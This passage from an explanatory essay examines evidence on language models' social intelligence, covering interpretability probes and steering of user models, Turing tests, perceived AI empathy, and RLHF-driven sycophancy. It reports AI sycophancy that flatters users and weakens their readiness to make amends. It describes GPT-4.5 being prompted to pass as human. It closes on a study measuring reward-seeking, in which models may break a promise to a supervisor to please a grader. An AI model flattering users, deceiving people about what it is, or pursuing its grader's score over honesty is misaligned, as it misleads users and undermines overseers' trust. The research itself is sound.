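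SOTOPIA's agents normally express themselves clearly, which real people often don't. *SocialVeil* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted SOTOPIA's scenes so that one agent was vague, hinted in ways that someone from another culture might misread, or was too upset to explain. The other agent received no special instructions. When GPT-4o-mini played the other agent, its score for reaching its goal fell from 7.60 out of 10 in normal conversations to between 5.25 and 5.61. Mutual understanding fell from 4.56 out of 5 to 1.76 with a vague partner, and the relationship suffered most when the partner was upset.

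Telling the models to ask clarifying questions and check their understanding made little difference. This fits Shaikh and colleagues' finding that prompting GPT-3.5 to ask more questions didn't teach it when to ask them. Training the models on successful conversations produced steady but limited improvement.

The experiment itself caused part of the failure, because it instructed the difficult agents to block understanding, for example by not confirming what they meant. A person in the second agent's place might have struggled too. Xuan and colleagues also tested only four small models, so the results are weak evidence about the best ones.

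### Does the gap count against social intelligence?

People don't always act on what they know about others. In a 2003 experiment by Keysar, Lin and Barr, participants hid an object, such as a roll of tape, in a paper bag. Another person, who didn't know what was in the bag, then asked them to move "the tape", meaning a cassette that both could see. Most participants tried to move the bag at least once. They knew the other person couldn't have meant the hidden roll, but they interpreted the request from their own point of view. Juneja and colleagues also mention evidence that adults fall back on their own view of a situation when they have a lot to think about.

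If any gap between knowing and doing ruled out social intelligence, few people would have it. The size and cause of the gap are what matter. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists three possible causes in language models. A model may lack the ability, it may have the ability but use it only when something prompts it to, or it may contain the right information but not use it when making choices.

The book treats the success of asking models for a prediction first as evidence that they need prompting. Results from the inspection game weaken that argument, because the question also helped models whose predictions were useless. Llama-3 failed to exploit a move it had been told about, which looks more like a missing connection between what it knows and what it does. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change what a model represents about its partner mid-interaction and see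 whether its actions changed.

For now, the gap makes written tests weaker evidence of social intelligence. Even children's scores don't always match their behaviour on the playground, and for a language model the link between score and behaviour has to be shown separately. Riemer and colleagues' experiment therefore weakens the claim that a high score proves social intelligence more than it weakens the claim that models could have it.

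Where the gap persists, it also counts directly against a system, because by Thorndike's definition a system that can only describe what the son needs has at most half of social intelligence. The son can't be expected to supply a reminder himself, but if a reminder closes the gap, the company that runs the chatbot can put one in its system instructions. The assistant people use would then have a skill that the model doesn't reliably show on its own.

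In some of the experiments, the gap was reversed, and a model acted well but answered questions about its partner badly. This isn't necessarily a defect, since a good waiter may know when to leave a table alone without being able to say how he knows. But it makes the skill harder to interpret, because a model that can't say what its partner will do may be following a habit that happens to suit that partner. DeepSeek-R1's success against the one-move player could have come from such a habit, since the success disappeared when the partner began to respond.

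## Is there a model of the other person inside the system?

Researchers can't tell from a chatbot's replies alone whether it worked something out about the son or followed a habit that happened to suit him, so they also look inside the system, using probes and causal interventions. This requires access to the model's weights, so most published experiments use fairly small models that anyone can download.

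### Probes and causal interventions

At every layer, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. These numbers are the internal activity that a probe reads. Suppose researchers want to know whether the activity reveals that a user is a nurse. They run the model on thousands of conversations with people whose jobs they know, and record the numbers h₁ to hₙ at the last token. The probe learns a weight for each number, plus a constant b, and computes a score:

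score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The classifier outputs "nurse" if the score is above zero. If it is usually right about conversations it wasn't trained on, the system's activity contains information about the user's job.

The model may still make no use of that information. Its activity carries traces of much of the text it has processed, and a probe can detect these traces whether or not they affect the next word. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) reviews two further reasons for caution. A complicated probe can learn the task by itself from the examples, and probes can score well even on networks with random weights, which have learnt nothing.

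A causal intervention tests whether the information matters. In an *interchange intervention*, researchers run the model on two texts, copy some of the activity from one run into the same place in the other, and let the model finish. In *steering*, they add a list of numbers v, multiplied by a strength α, to the activity h:

h′ = h + αv

Almost any large disturbance will change what a model writes, so a changed output isn't enough evidence on its own. Researchers also need either a hypothesis that predicts the new output or a comparison with random disturbances of the same size.

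### How a model keeps track of beliefs in a story

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used interchange interventions to find out how models answer questions about characters' beliefs. In a typical story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. Bob believes the bottle contains beer, but if he can't see what Carla is doing, the right answer to what he believes the cup contains is "unknown".

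The researchers found that the models use what they call a *lookback*, which resembles a library catalogue. A catalogue card doesn't contain the book, only a number that leads to the right shelf. In Llama-3 70B, the model they describe in most detail, the process has four steps:

1. **Numbering.** The model labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Bob is the first character, the bottle is the first container and beer is the first drink.
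2. **Binding.** At the word "beer", the model stores copies of the labels for Bob and the bottle, which serve as an address. Next to them it stores the label "first drink".
3. **Finding the label.** When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model copies their labels to the last token of the prompt, a colon. There they serve as a pointer. The pointer matches the address at "beer", so the model retrieves the label "first drink".
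4. **Finding the word.** That label becomes a new pointer, which leads back to the word "beer".

Attention does the matching. At the colon, the model computes a list of numbers q, the query, and for each earlier token s it computes another list kₛ, the key. It then weights the earlier tokens like this:

weight of token s ∝ exp(q · kₛ / √d)

The dot means the model multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and d is the length of each list. When a pointer matches an address, this sum is large, so most of the weight goes to the token that holds the address.

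Looking up facts indirectly, through labels, makes sense because the model processes the story before the question. It can't prepare an answer to every possible question, but it can store each fact with a label that makes it easy to find.

The best evidence for the labels comes from an experiment with a second story. In the original run, the answer was "coffee", the second drink in the story. The second story used new drinks and reversed the order of the characters and containers. Carla now came first and filled her cup with tea, so the right answer was "tea", the first drink. The researchers then copied the activity at the colon from the second run into the original run, one layer at a time.

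| Layers at which they copied the activity | Answer in the original run | What the copied activity contained |
|---|---|---|
| 34 to 52 | Beer | The label "first drink" |
| After 56 | Tea | The word itself |

"Beer" wasn't the answer to either run. It appeared because the copied activity didn't yet contain "tea", only a pointer to the first drink, and the first drink in the original story was Bob's beer. The researchers found this effect consistently across 80 pairs of stories.

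This is hard to explain if the model only associates "Carla" and "cup" with whatever drink tends to appear near them. Copying that association should have left the answer as "coffee" or changed it to "tea". The pointer hypothesis predicted "beer", which makes the result much more informative than another correct answer would have been. In a related experiment, Prakash and colleagues swapped the addresses and labels stored at the two drinks, and the model answered with the other character's drink.

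But a model could correctly answer "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?" without representing Bob's beliefs, because the answer is the same as for "What did Bob put in the bottle?" Another set of stories comes closer to testing whether the model tracks beliefs, because they state whether one character can see what the other is doing. The model gives this statement a label and later uses the label to fetch information about the character being watched. When the researchers took activity from a story in which the character could see and copied it into one in which the character couldn't, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink. The model had therefore represented who could see whom, and this affected its answer about what a character believed. Because the stories had only two characters, the researchers couldn't determine exactly what information the model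 fetched.

The stories were also very simple. They came from four templates, and the researchers told the model in the prompt that characters form beliefs only about what they do or see. The researchers analysed only stories that the model had answered correctly, and most of the smaller models they tried couldn't do the task reliably. The characters were sometimes ignorant but never mistaken. However, the researchers found the same mechanism when they used a more varied set of stories by other authors.

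A sceptic could add that looking things up by label is ordinary bookkeeping, which would work just as well for warehouse stock. This fits the earlier finding that two models solved false-belief stories partly with mechanisms they also used for outdated photographs and computer code. But people also need ordinary memory to keep track of who saw what, and we don't count that against their social understanding. The more serious limitation is that none of the characters was talking to the model. The son might mention that he hasn't rung his sister yet, but he won't spell out that she can't observe his conversation with the doctor, so the chatbot would have to infer what she doesn't know.

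### Reading facts about the user

A chatbot would need a model of the user to treat the student and the son differently for the right reasons. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for one in Meta's Llama-2-Chat 13B. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users of a particular age, gender, education level or socioeconomic status, and collected several thousand conversations for each attribute. They trained probes to read the attribute from Llama-2-Chat's activity just after a phrase such as "I think the age of this user is". The probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

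The researchers took this as evidence of a user model and built a dashboard that showed people how the chatbot seemed to represent them. When 19 people tried it, the probes were right 78% of the time after six turns, and less often for women than for men.

Garg doubts that the higher figures show much about the model, because someone could make the same guesses from the wording of the conversations. He trained a classifier that used no language model, only counts of short sequences of words and letters. Its accuracy is a *floor*, the level that anyone can reach from simple features of the text. The most that anyone could achieve with all the available information is the *ceiling*. A probe's score is informative only to the extent that it rises from the floor towards the ceiling:

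share of the gap recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The table shows the floors next to the probes' scores. Chance is the accuracy of always guessing the most common group.

| | Chance | Floor from wording alone | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

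For gender, Garg couldn't estimate the ceiling, so he set it to 1. The probe's score is then (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25 (he gets 0.27 from unrounded figures). If simple word counts had done no better than chance, the same probe would have scored (0.94 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.88.

Even the 0.25 is unreliable. The 95% confidence interval for the floor runs from 0.89 to 0.94, and the share would be 0.45 at the low end and 0 at the high end. For education, the share is negative because the probe did slightly worse than the word counts. When the gap is this small, comparing the scores directly makes more sense, and all four probes are within the margin of error of the floor.

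The floor is high because the test was easy. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat wrote the users' messages specifically to reflect each attribute, so the messages were full of clues. Some of these clues were patterns specific to the system that wrote them. When Garg trained his classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, its accuracy for gender fell to 0.76.

The same method supports some other probe-based claims. In one earlier study, researchers trained probes on number comparisons to tell true statements from false ones, then tested them on statements about Spanish translations. Garg's word counts scored 0.49 on the translation statements, no better than guessing, while the probes scored 0.97. The wording of the number comparisons couldn't have helped with translations, so the probes must have detected something more general in the model.

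Garg stresses that a high floor doesn't show that Llama-2-Chat lacks a user model. All of a chatbot's information about the son comes from text, so even if it understood him perfectly, a probe would find no information from any other source. The test with 19 real people avoids the artificial clues, but Garg's floors cover only the invented users, so we don't know how much of that 78% word counts could have matched. A better test would use conversations in which the wording doesn't reveal the attribute, or would change the supposed user model and see what happens.

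### Writing to the user model

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, developed a method for changing a system's internal model of the user. They point out that this internal model is what matters, and that it may not match the actual user. They therefore ask the system about the user and don't need to know anything about the actual users themselves.

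The method uses two copies of the same model, a *teacher* and a *student*, and changes the weights of neither. It has four stages:

1. The teacher processes a conversation and answers multiple-choice questions about the user, for instance whether he has a low, middle or high income. The researchers record the probability it gives each option, and vary the order of the options in case the model prefers a particular letter.
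2. A set of learned weights, A, compresses the teacher's activity h after the conversation into a list of 128 numbers, v = Ah. This list is the *user vector*, and it is 32 times shorter than h.
3. The student sees the question but not the conversation. A second set of learned weights, B, converts the user vector back to full length and adds it to the student's activity: h′ = h + Bv.
4. The researchers adjust A and B until the student's answers match the teacher's as closely as possible.

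They measure the mismatch between the answers with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(x) × log(p(x) / q(x))

The sum is over the possible answers x, where p is the teacher's probability for each answer and q is the student's. In a made-up example, if the teacher gives low, middle and high income 70%, 20% and 10%, and the student gives each a third, D is about 0.30. If the student gave the same probabilities as the teacher, D would be 0. The student isn't given the conversation, so its only information about this user comes from the 128 numbers.

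The researchers trained A and B on about 50,000 conversations, many of them from real chats, and used 13 attributes, including the user's gender, income, education, emotional state and trust in AI. To steer the model from one value to another, such as from "male" to "female", they added the difference between the average user vectors for the two values to the model's activity. They then counted how often the model's answer about the user changed to the target. The results are for Llama-3.1 8B.

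| What the researchers added | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| A direction from the user vectors | 78% |
| A direction from the ordinary activity | 21% |
| A random direction | 13% |

All three changes were the same size at any given strength, and the researchers reported the best strength for each method, so simply disturbing the model can't explain the difference between 78% and 13%. Using the ordinary activity worked little better than using a random direction, even though probes could read the attributes from it slightly better than from the user vectors. Evidently, information can be easy to read from a model's activity in a form that is of little use for changing its answers.

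The method worked less well on two other models. In Qwen3 8B, random directions changed 27% of the answers, and the user vectors changed about twice as many.

The steering was also imprecise. When the researchers changed one attribute in Llama, answers about the other twelve changed 37% of the time on average, more often than ordinary steering changed its target attribute. Some spillover is reasonable, since someone who learns that the son is a consultant surgeon should also revise their guess about his income. But the average doesn't distinguish sensible revisions from damage. If making the model treat the son as medically trained also makes it treat him as cheerful, the researchers have changed its overall picture of him rather than a single belief.

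The test also resembles the training. The researchers built the user vectors to control answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, so success on such questions is weak evidence of how the model would treat that user. They give a few examples of free writing in which steering changed a film recommendation or the main character of a story. In another, changing the user's inferred income from middle to low led the model to suggest cheaper travel. Steering changed the content in these examples, not just the vocabulary, as the capability reading predicts, but a few chosen examples can't show how often this happens.

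### A person or a stereotype?

A system can have a user model that affects its replies and still misunderstand the user. It might treat the son as a typical member of some group. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested this by giving three small models conflicting information about users. For example, a simulated user introduced himself as a man and then asked for advice about hobbies stereotypically associated with women, such as clothing design. In other conversations, the user gave no background or the topics were neutral. The researchers created 14,000 conversations from templates, each with six rounds after the introduction, and used probes to read what the models represented about the user.

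Stereotyped topics often changed the models' internal representation of users who said nothing about their background. After conversations about stereotypically Asian food, hobbies and the like, the probe classified Gemma 2's user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. For Llama 3.1, the figure rose from 0% to 24.6%.

An explicit statement from the user helped but didn't always override stereotypes. When users' interests clashed with their stated gender, the probe read the wrong gender from Llama's activity up to 38.6% of the time, and Gemma did worse. When users said they were white but had interests stereotypically associated with another group, the probe read that group from Gemma's activity more often than the stated one.

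This mostly didn't show in what the models wrote. When users asked what their race or gender was, the models almost never named the stereotyped group. But when a user with stereotypically Asian interests asked for a story about a festival from "my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Developers may have trained the models to avoid saying such things outright, which would be another form of the gaming problem and a reason to look inside a model as well as ask it questions.

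Neplenbroek and colleagues could also correct the models by steering their activity towards the identity the user had stated, which made the models mention that identity more often in their answers. When they steered towards "no information" instead, the answers mentioned the stereotyped group even more. The researchers could change which category the models put the user in, but couldn't stop them from categorising the user.

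Part of this evidence depends on whether the probes measure what the researchers intended. They trained the probes on short introductions, such as "I am a 16-year-old". Holmov and colleagues found that probes of this kind don't transfer well to natural conversation. On a scale from 0 to 1, one such probe of Llama-3.1 8B scored 0.99 on similar introductions but only 0.43 on natural conversations. A probe trained on the natural conversations scored about 0.7 on both. The comparison favoured the second probe, because it had learnt to predict the model's own guesses about its users, and those guesses were counted as the right answers for the natural conversations. Still, a model may represent a stated age differently from one it has to infer.

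Holmov and colleagues' user vectors were also very similar to one another. The average similarity between a user's vector and the overall average was about 0.9, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The overall average corresponded to a male, European, middle-income, emotionally neutral user with no political leanings. The researchers attribute this partly to the conversations they used. Any listener has to start with some assumptions, so a default isn't necessarily a stereotype, but this one would be a poor starting point for the son if the model were slow to move away from it.

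The three models organised the differences between users in similar ways. After a simple rotation, the researchers could transfer a user vector from one model to another, and the second model adopted the first one's belief about the user in 53% to 54% of the cases in which the two had disagreed. With a random rotation, the figure was 30%. This suggests that the vectors capture more than the quirks of one network. However, models trained on much the same human writing could just as easily share stereotypes about people as insights into them.

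### The cue or the person behind it

Some apparent effects of a user model may come from the topic of conversation. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in small cues about the user, such as a mention of celebrating Kwanzaa, an African American holiday. Each conversation ended with a request for five films. The cues often led models to recommend more films that people associate with the group the cue suggested. In the clearest cases, the more a cue changed a model's internal activity, the more it changed the recommendations.

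The researchers then averaged the changes in activity to find a direction v for each kind of cue, and subtracted some of the activity along it:

h′ = h − α(v · h)v

Here v has length 1, and v · h is the amount of activity in that direction. With α = 1, the formula removes this activity completely. In one experiment on Qwen3 8B with α = 5, the share of films associated with the user's race fell by 0.128, or about two fewer films in every three lists of five. Using a random direction instead had almost no effect. Telling the models to ignore demographics generally worked less well and sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect.

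These results show that the activity affects the recommendations, but "removing" misdescribes the strongest intervention. Setting α = 5 multiplies the activity along v by 1 − 5 = −4, which reverses it and makes it four times as large. The interventions were also often imprecise. Of 18 attempts to reduce one cue's influence while leaving another alone, seven made the targeted films significantly less common, and only three of those seven kept the films linked to the other cue at the same level.

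Yan and colleagues don't claim that the models inferred anyone's identity. A user who has just mentioned Kwanzaa may get films about Black families because the model has classified him as Black, or because it is continuing with a related subject. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, since the cue changes both the user's apparent identity and the topic.

Real conversations give more support to the explanation from topics. According to *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), models had difficulty inferring people's demographic characteristics from their earlier chats, whether the researchers asked them directly or used probes. Their advice on important questions differed only slightly between demographic groups, but it varied with what people had talked about, sometimes for no obvious reason. For instance, models were more likely to recommend seeing a doctor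 to users who had discussed animals and pets, which does not show insight into those users.

### What a model of a person would have to do

Using general knowledge about groups is compatible with understanding someone. A good doctor who meets the son for the first time also has to rely on what people in his position usually need. She differs from someone who stereotypes him in how she responds to further evidence, and Bayes' rule gives a standard for that response.

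If one in fifty users like him is a nurse, the odds that he is one start at 1 to 49. Suppose he says he is a nurse, and a nurse in his position would say so 30% of the time but someone else only 0.1% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 300, so the odds become roughly 6 to 1. If he then asks several questions in plain English, the odds should fall somewhat, but a nurse whose father is ill may well ask plain questions. The system would be relying on a stereotype if it soon gave his choice of words more weight than what he had said about himself.

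By this standard, Gemma stereotyped users in the conversations with conflicting information, and Llama did so less often. When users stated their background and then talked about neutral topics, Llama retained that information more than 90% of the time. A model can therefore retain what users say about themselves and still give too much weight to their hobbies.

Most of the attributes in these experiments would also be of little use for understanding the son, even if the models represented them perfectly. His gender and income don't determine whether he wants survival figures. His emotional state, which Holmov and colleagues included among their 13 attributes, is more relevant, but "sad" and "stressed" also describe millions of other people. Understanding him would also mean representing what he knows, what he wants to avoid hearing, what he has told his family, and how these facts are connected.

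The lookback experiments suggest how a model could do this, because the model in them stored facts under the right person's label and retrieved them when a question required them. Researchers could try the same technique on two versions of a conversation with a user. In one, the son mentions that he has told his sister about the diagnosis, and in the other that he hasn't. Later he asks for help with a birthday message to her. The researchers would copy the activity that seems to represent what she knows from one conversation into the other. If this changed whether the message mentioned their father's illness, but didn't change the chatbot's explanations to the son, the model would have kept her knowledge separate from his and used it to decide what to write. A stereotype about sons or sisters couldn't produce that result, because the two conversations would involve the same people and differ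 only in what the sister had been told.

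## Is human approval good evidence of social skill?

Most users can't look inside a chatbot, so they judge it by how a conversation with it feels. ELIZA, a 1960s program that fooled some users, is the standard example of why that feeling can mislead. Its best-known version played a psychotherapist by searching each message for keywords and applying a rule to them. If the son had typed that his father was ill, a rule for family words could have produced "Tell me more about your family". Researchers call people's tendency to see human qualities in such simple programs the *ELIZA effect*.

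### A Turing test with ELIZA as the baseline

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports a series of experiments comparing modern language models with ELIZA. Jones and Bergen released the first results in 2025. An interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited online, who took turns as interrogator and human witness. Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if interrogators can't pick out the human more often than chance, which is half the time.

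The researchers told every language model that it was taking part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. They also gave some models a *persona prompt*, an instruction to act like a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table shows the percentage of games in which interrogators took the AI system for the human.

| | Students | Online participants |
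|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 69 | 76 |
| Llama 3.1 405B with the persona | 45 | 65 |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 28 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 405B without it | 26 | 47 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 |
| GPT-4o without it | 17 | 25 |

In a later version with fifteen-minute conversations, interrogators chose GPT-5 with the persona as the human 59% of the time, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%. The five-minute version had given much the same result.

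Across both groups, GPT-4.5 with the persona won 73% of its games, so interrogators judged it to be the human far more often than they picked the real one. It evidently matched their expectations of how a human writes better than the humans did. Similar expectations explain some of ELIZA's wins, since a few interrogators chose it because they didn't think an AI would be so rude.

Interrogators asked about things like opinions, emotions and experiences in half of the games, and about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often explained their verdicts by citing the witness's style of writing. Asking about human experiences was one of the least effective strategies. Jones and Bergen suggest that this is because models are trained on so much text about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, which would make it another case of the gaming problem. The students were better than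 the online participants at spotting the AI, possibly because they could ask about campus slang and lunch spots, which were part of their common ground with the human witness.

### Who supplied the social skill?

Without the persona prompt, GPT-4.5's overall win rate fell from 73% to 36%. A defender of the pattern reading can say that the researchers did the social part of the work, because they had tried five prompts on seven models and kept the persona that worked best. Working out how you come across to a stranger is a large part of social intelligence, and GPT-4.5 didn't work out for itself that a shy teenager's slang would be more convincing than an assistant's tidy sentences, though it knew its goal with or without the persona. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human-like but may be less able "to figure out what it would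 take".

A defender of the capability reading can answer that the model still had to write every reply. An instruction to act like an introverted 19-year-old doesn't specify how to respond to a joke about a psychology exam, and ELIZA could not have used the instruction at all. Jones and Bergen add that every AI system needs instructions of some kind, and that a developer could train the same behaviour into a model. Post-training had also taught the models to write like assistants, whereas the human witnesses only had to be themselves. On this view, the skill belongs to the model and its prompt together, as it does in any deployed assistant.

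Both arguments leave out whether GPT-4.5 adapted to each interrogator. It played the same character for everyone, and if the same kind of short, slangy reply convinced them all, its success came from one well-chosen style. Researchers could test this by checking whether replies written for one interrogator would have worked equally well on another.

The result hardly affects the participation view, because the model had nothing at stake, the conversation ended after a few minutes, and success meant making a stranger believe something false.

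### The words and the label

People can rate the same reply to someone in distress differently depending on who they think wrote it. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, finds that people rate AI-written text as more empathic than human-written text, but rate a text as less empathic if they think an AI wrote it.

In nine studies with 6,282 participants, Rubin, Perry and colleagues (2025) used only AI-generated replies and varied whether people thought a human or an AI had written them. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* reports that people found the same kind of message more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought it came from a human. The difference was largest for replies that expressed shared feeling and care. Some participants suspected, without prompting, that a supposedly human writer had used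 AI, and they also felt less supported. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that participants would wait days or weeks for a human's reply when a chatbot could answer at once.

To measure both effects, researchers have to vary who wrote a reply and, separately, who people think wrote it. The ratings in this table are invented.

| | Told that a person wrote it | Told that an AI wrote it |
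|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| An AI wrote it | 5.6 | 5.1 |

The AI's words score 0.6 points higher than the human's in both columns, and the AI label lowers the score by 0.5 points in both rows. Researchers who used only honest labels would compare 5.0 with 5.1 and conclude that the human and the AI were almost the same.

When raters are told they are judging a chatbot, a low rating is therefore poor evidence that it lacks skill. A high rating from raters who aren't told is not strong evidence of skill, because the capability reading and the pattern reading both predict a kind reply to bad news.

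We would expect this effect of the label from Perry's earlier argument about empathy, since the son can't take a chatbot's sympathy as a sign that anyone has given up time for him. The effect may also reflect a general distrust of AI. In *Parents Rate Expert and Family Advice As More Trustworthy Than AI*, Fleck Dillen, Mclain and colleagues (2026) showed parents advice about sleep and anger. The parents judged it less trustworthy and ethical when it was attributed to ChatGPT than to an expert or to family and friends, even though practical advice about bedtime doesn't depend much on whether the adviser cares.

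### Children who asked ChatGPT about people

Young children may have less of this distrust. SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes an experiment at Uppsala University, which Kim Astor, Gustaf Gredebäck and two other researchers published in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports* in September 2026. Seventy children aged six or eight heard 21 questions. For each one, they chose to get the answer from either a parent, who was on the phone in a nearby room, or ChatGPT's voice mode. Seven questions were about facts, such as the distance to the moon, seven were about the child's own life, such as their first word, and seven were about understanding people, such as what it means if someone looks at you a lot but doesn't say anything.

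The table shows the average scores, which could range from −7 (the child always chose the parent) to 7 (the child always chose ChatGPT).

| | Six-year-olds | Eight-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 2.23 | 2.09 |
| Understanding people | 2.74 | 2.83 |
| The child's own life | −2.60 | −4.26 |

A score of 2.74 corresponds to choosing ChatGPT for about five of the seven questions. The difference between questions about people and questions about facts wasn't statistically significant, so the children seem to have treated both as things ChatGPT would know. Still, 82% said the AI could make mistakes, so they weren't simply naive about it. One child explained that "the AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me".

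The children, all from one Swedish university city, chose before they heard an answer, so their choices show what they expected of ChatGPT, not how well it understood people. The researchers had also told it not to ask follow-up questions. That would be a handicap in a real conversation, because the best response to a child who is being stared at may be to ask who is staring. Novelty could explain part of the children's preference, since they had just spent about five minutes chatting with ChatGPT, which had their names and interests.

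Children have shown a similar preference with simpler technology. *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants* reports that more children wanted to take a science question to a voice assistant, such as Alexa, than to a teacher.

### How training on approval can reward pleasing people

Approval has another weakness as evidence, which is that developers train chatbots to get it. In one common method, the developer collects people's choices between pairs of replies and uses them to train a second program, the *reward model*, which gives each reply a score r. The scores are meant to predict how often people will prefer reply A to reply B:

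P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The developer then trains the chatbot to write replies with higher scores, while a penalty of strength β discourages it from moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If training finds the best balance between the two, it changes the odds of writing A instead of B like this:

odds afterwards = odds before × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Suppose reply A agrees with the user, reply B gently corrects him, and raters choose A 60% of the time. The scores then differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4055. If the chatbot used to write A and B equally often and β is 0.1, it will now write A about 58 times as often as B. These numbers are invented, but they show how a slight preference among raters can lead the chatbot to agree almost every time.

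This can happen even if the raters aren't vain, because they see a reply before anyone has acted on it, when a pleasing answer and a helpful one often look the same. *Sycophancy* is adapting to what a user wants to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them. A chatbot that has learnt sycophancy will do well in any later study that measures social skill by asking people whether they liked the reply.

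### What social sycophancy does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They call this *social* sycophancy because the model approves of the user's conduct or character, where earlier research had mostly looked at agreement with factual claims. Their 2025 preprint gives the measure they used:

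endorsement rate = replies that affirm the action / (replies that affirm it + replies that don't)

The counts here include only replies that took a clear position. For general requests for advice, this was a median of 885 of 3,027 replies per model, but Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted the remaining replies in various ways.

They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post they chose. On average, the models cleared the writer in 51% of cases, which is close to what a coin toss would produce, since the models could only answer yes or no. The result therefore shows poor judgement more clearly than it shows flattery. Showing flattery would require comparing these posts with ones in which the writer was in the right.

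The experiments on people are more informative. In one of them, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds of messages. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified. Participants who talked to the approving version rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, make things better or change their behaviour. Yet they rated the approving version's replies 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again.

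The experiment compared the approving chatbot with one that disapproved of participants, so it can't show how much of the difference came from the approval. A neutral adviser might have left people somewhere in between. The researchers also heard only one side of each conflict, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. This second objection doesn't apply to another experiment, in which 804 people imagined themselves in conflicts where the forum had judged the writer to be wrong. Reading an approving reply raised their sense of being in the right by about two points.

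Of the two versions of GPT-4o, the approving one was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view, which bears directly on social intelligence. If the son asks whether he was right to shout at his sister, a reply that leaves her out can please him without showing any understanding of the quarrel.

Participants described the approving version as objective or fair about as often as the other one. According to The Decoder, telling people that an AI had written the reply didn't reduce the effect, and neither did a neutral tone. In Rubin and colleagues' studies, labeling a reply as AI-written made its sympathy feel less valuable, but the label apparently doesn't protect people against flattery.

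### Telling warmth from flattery

Cheng and colleagues tested the models between March and August 2025, and developers have since replaced many of them. More recent studies have concentrated on measuring sycophancy. Several use *ELEPHANT* (2025), a test that builds on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of *face*, the value people get from their self-image. *ELEPHANT* defines social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's face. This can mean offering undeserved praise or holding back a correction the user needs, according to *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of advice about romantic relationships.

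ELEPHANT uses language models to check whether a reply validates the user's feelings, is indirect, or accepts the user's framing of the problem. The imagined reply to the son would score badly on the first two checks because it opens with a line about the news and doesn't give him the survival figures straight away. But neither choice is flattery if it suits him.

*FIGS* (2026) makes this criticism of ELEPHANT and tests it on replies from GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model. Replies written to be as cold as possible passed all three of ELEPHANT's checks, but most failed a separate check in FIGS for *calibrated validation*, which requires a reply to acknowledge the user's feelings as far as the situation warrants. Training a chatbot only to do well on ELEPHANT's three checks could therefore make it worse at dealing with people.

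The fourth part of ELEPHANT avoids this problem by presenting the same conflict from both sides. Suppose the son tells a chatbot that his sister is wrong to keep their father's diagnosis from their grandmother, and the sister asks the same chatbot about the disagreement. If it tells each of them that they are right, it fails, because its judgement depends on who is asking. Being warm to both of them does not count as a failure.

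The most recent study, *Beyond Small Talk* (2026), tracks how validation, indirectness and framing change as simulated users reveal more about themselves over a conversation. It leaves out the two-sided test, which didn't fit that design. If a chatbot becomes more validating as someone confides in it, we can't tell from the three remaining checks whether it is becoming more sycophantic or responding sensibly to more painful news.

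### Models that side with their grader

A model could also behave well throughout its training for the wrong reason. A model that cares about helping the user and one that only tracks what earns a high score will act alike whenever helping earns that score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the automated *grader*, the program that scores the model's work, rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set implied the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

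They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from earlier and later in one training run.

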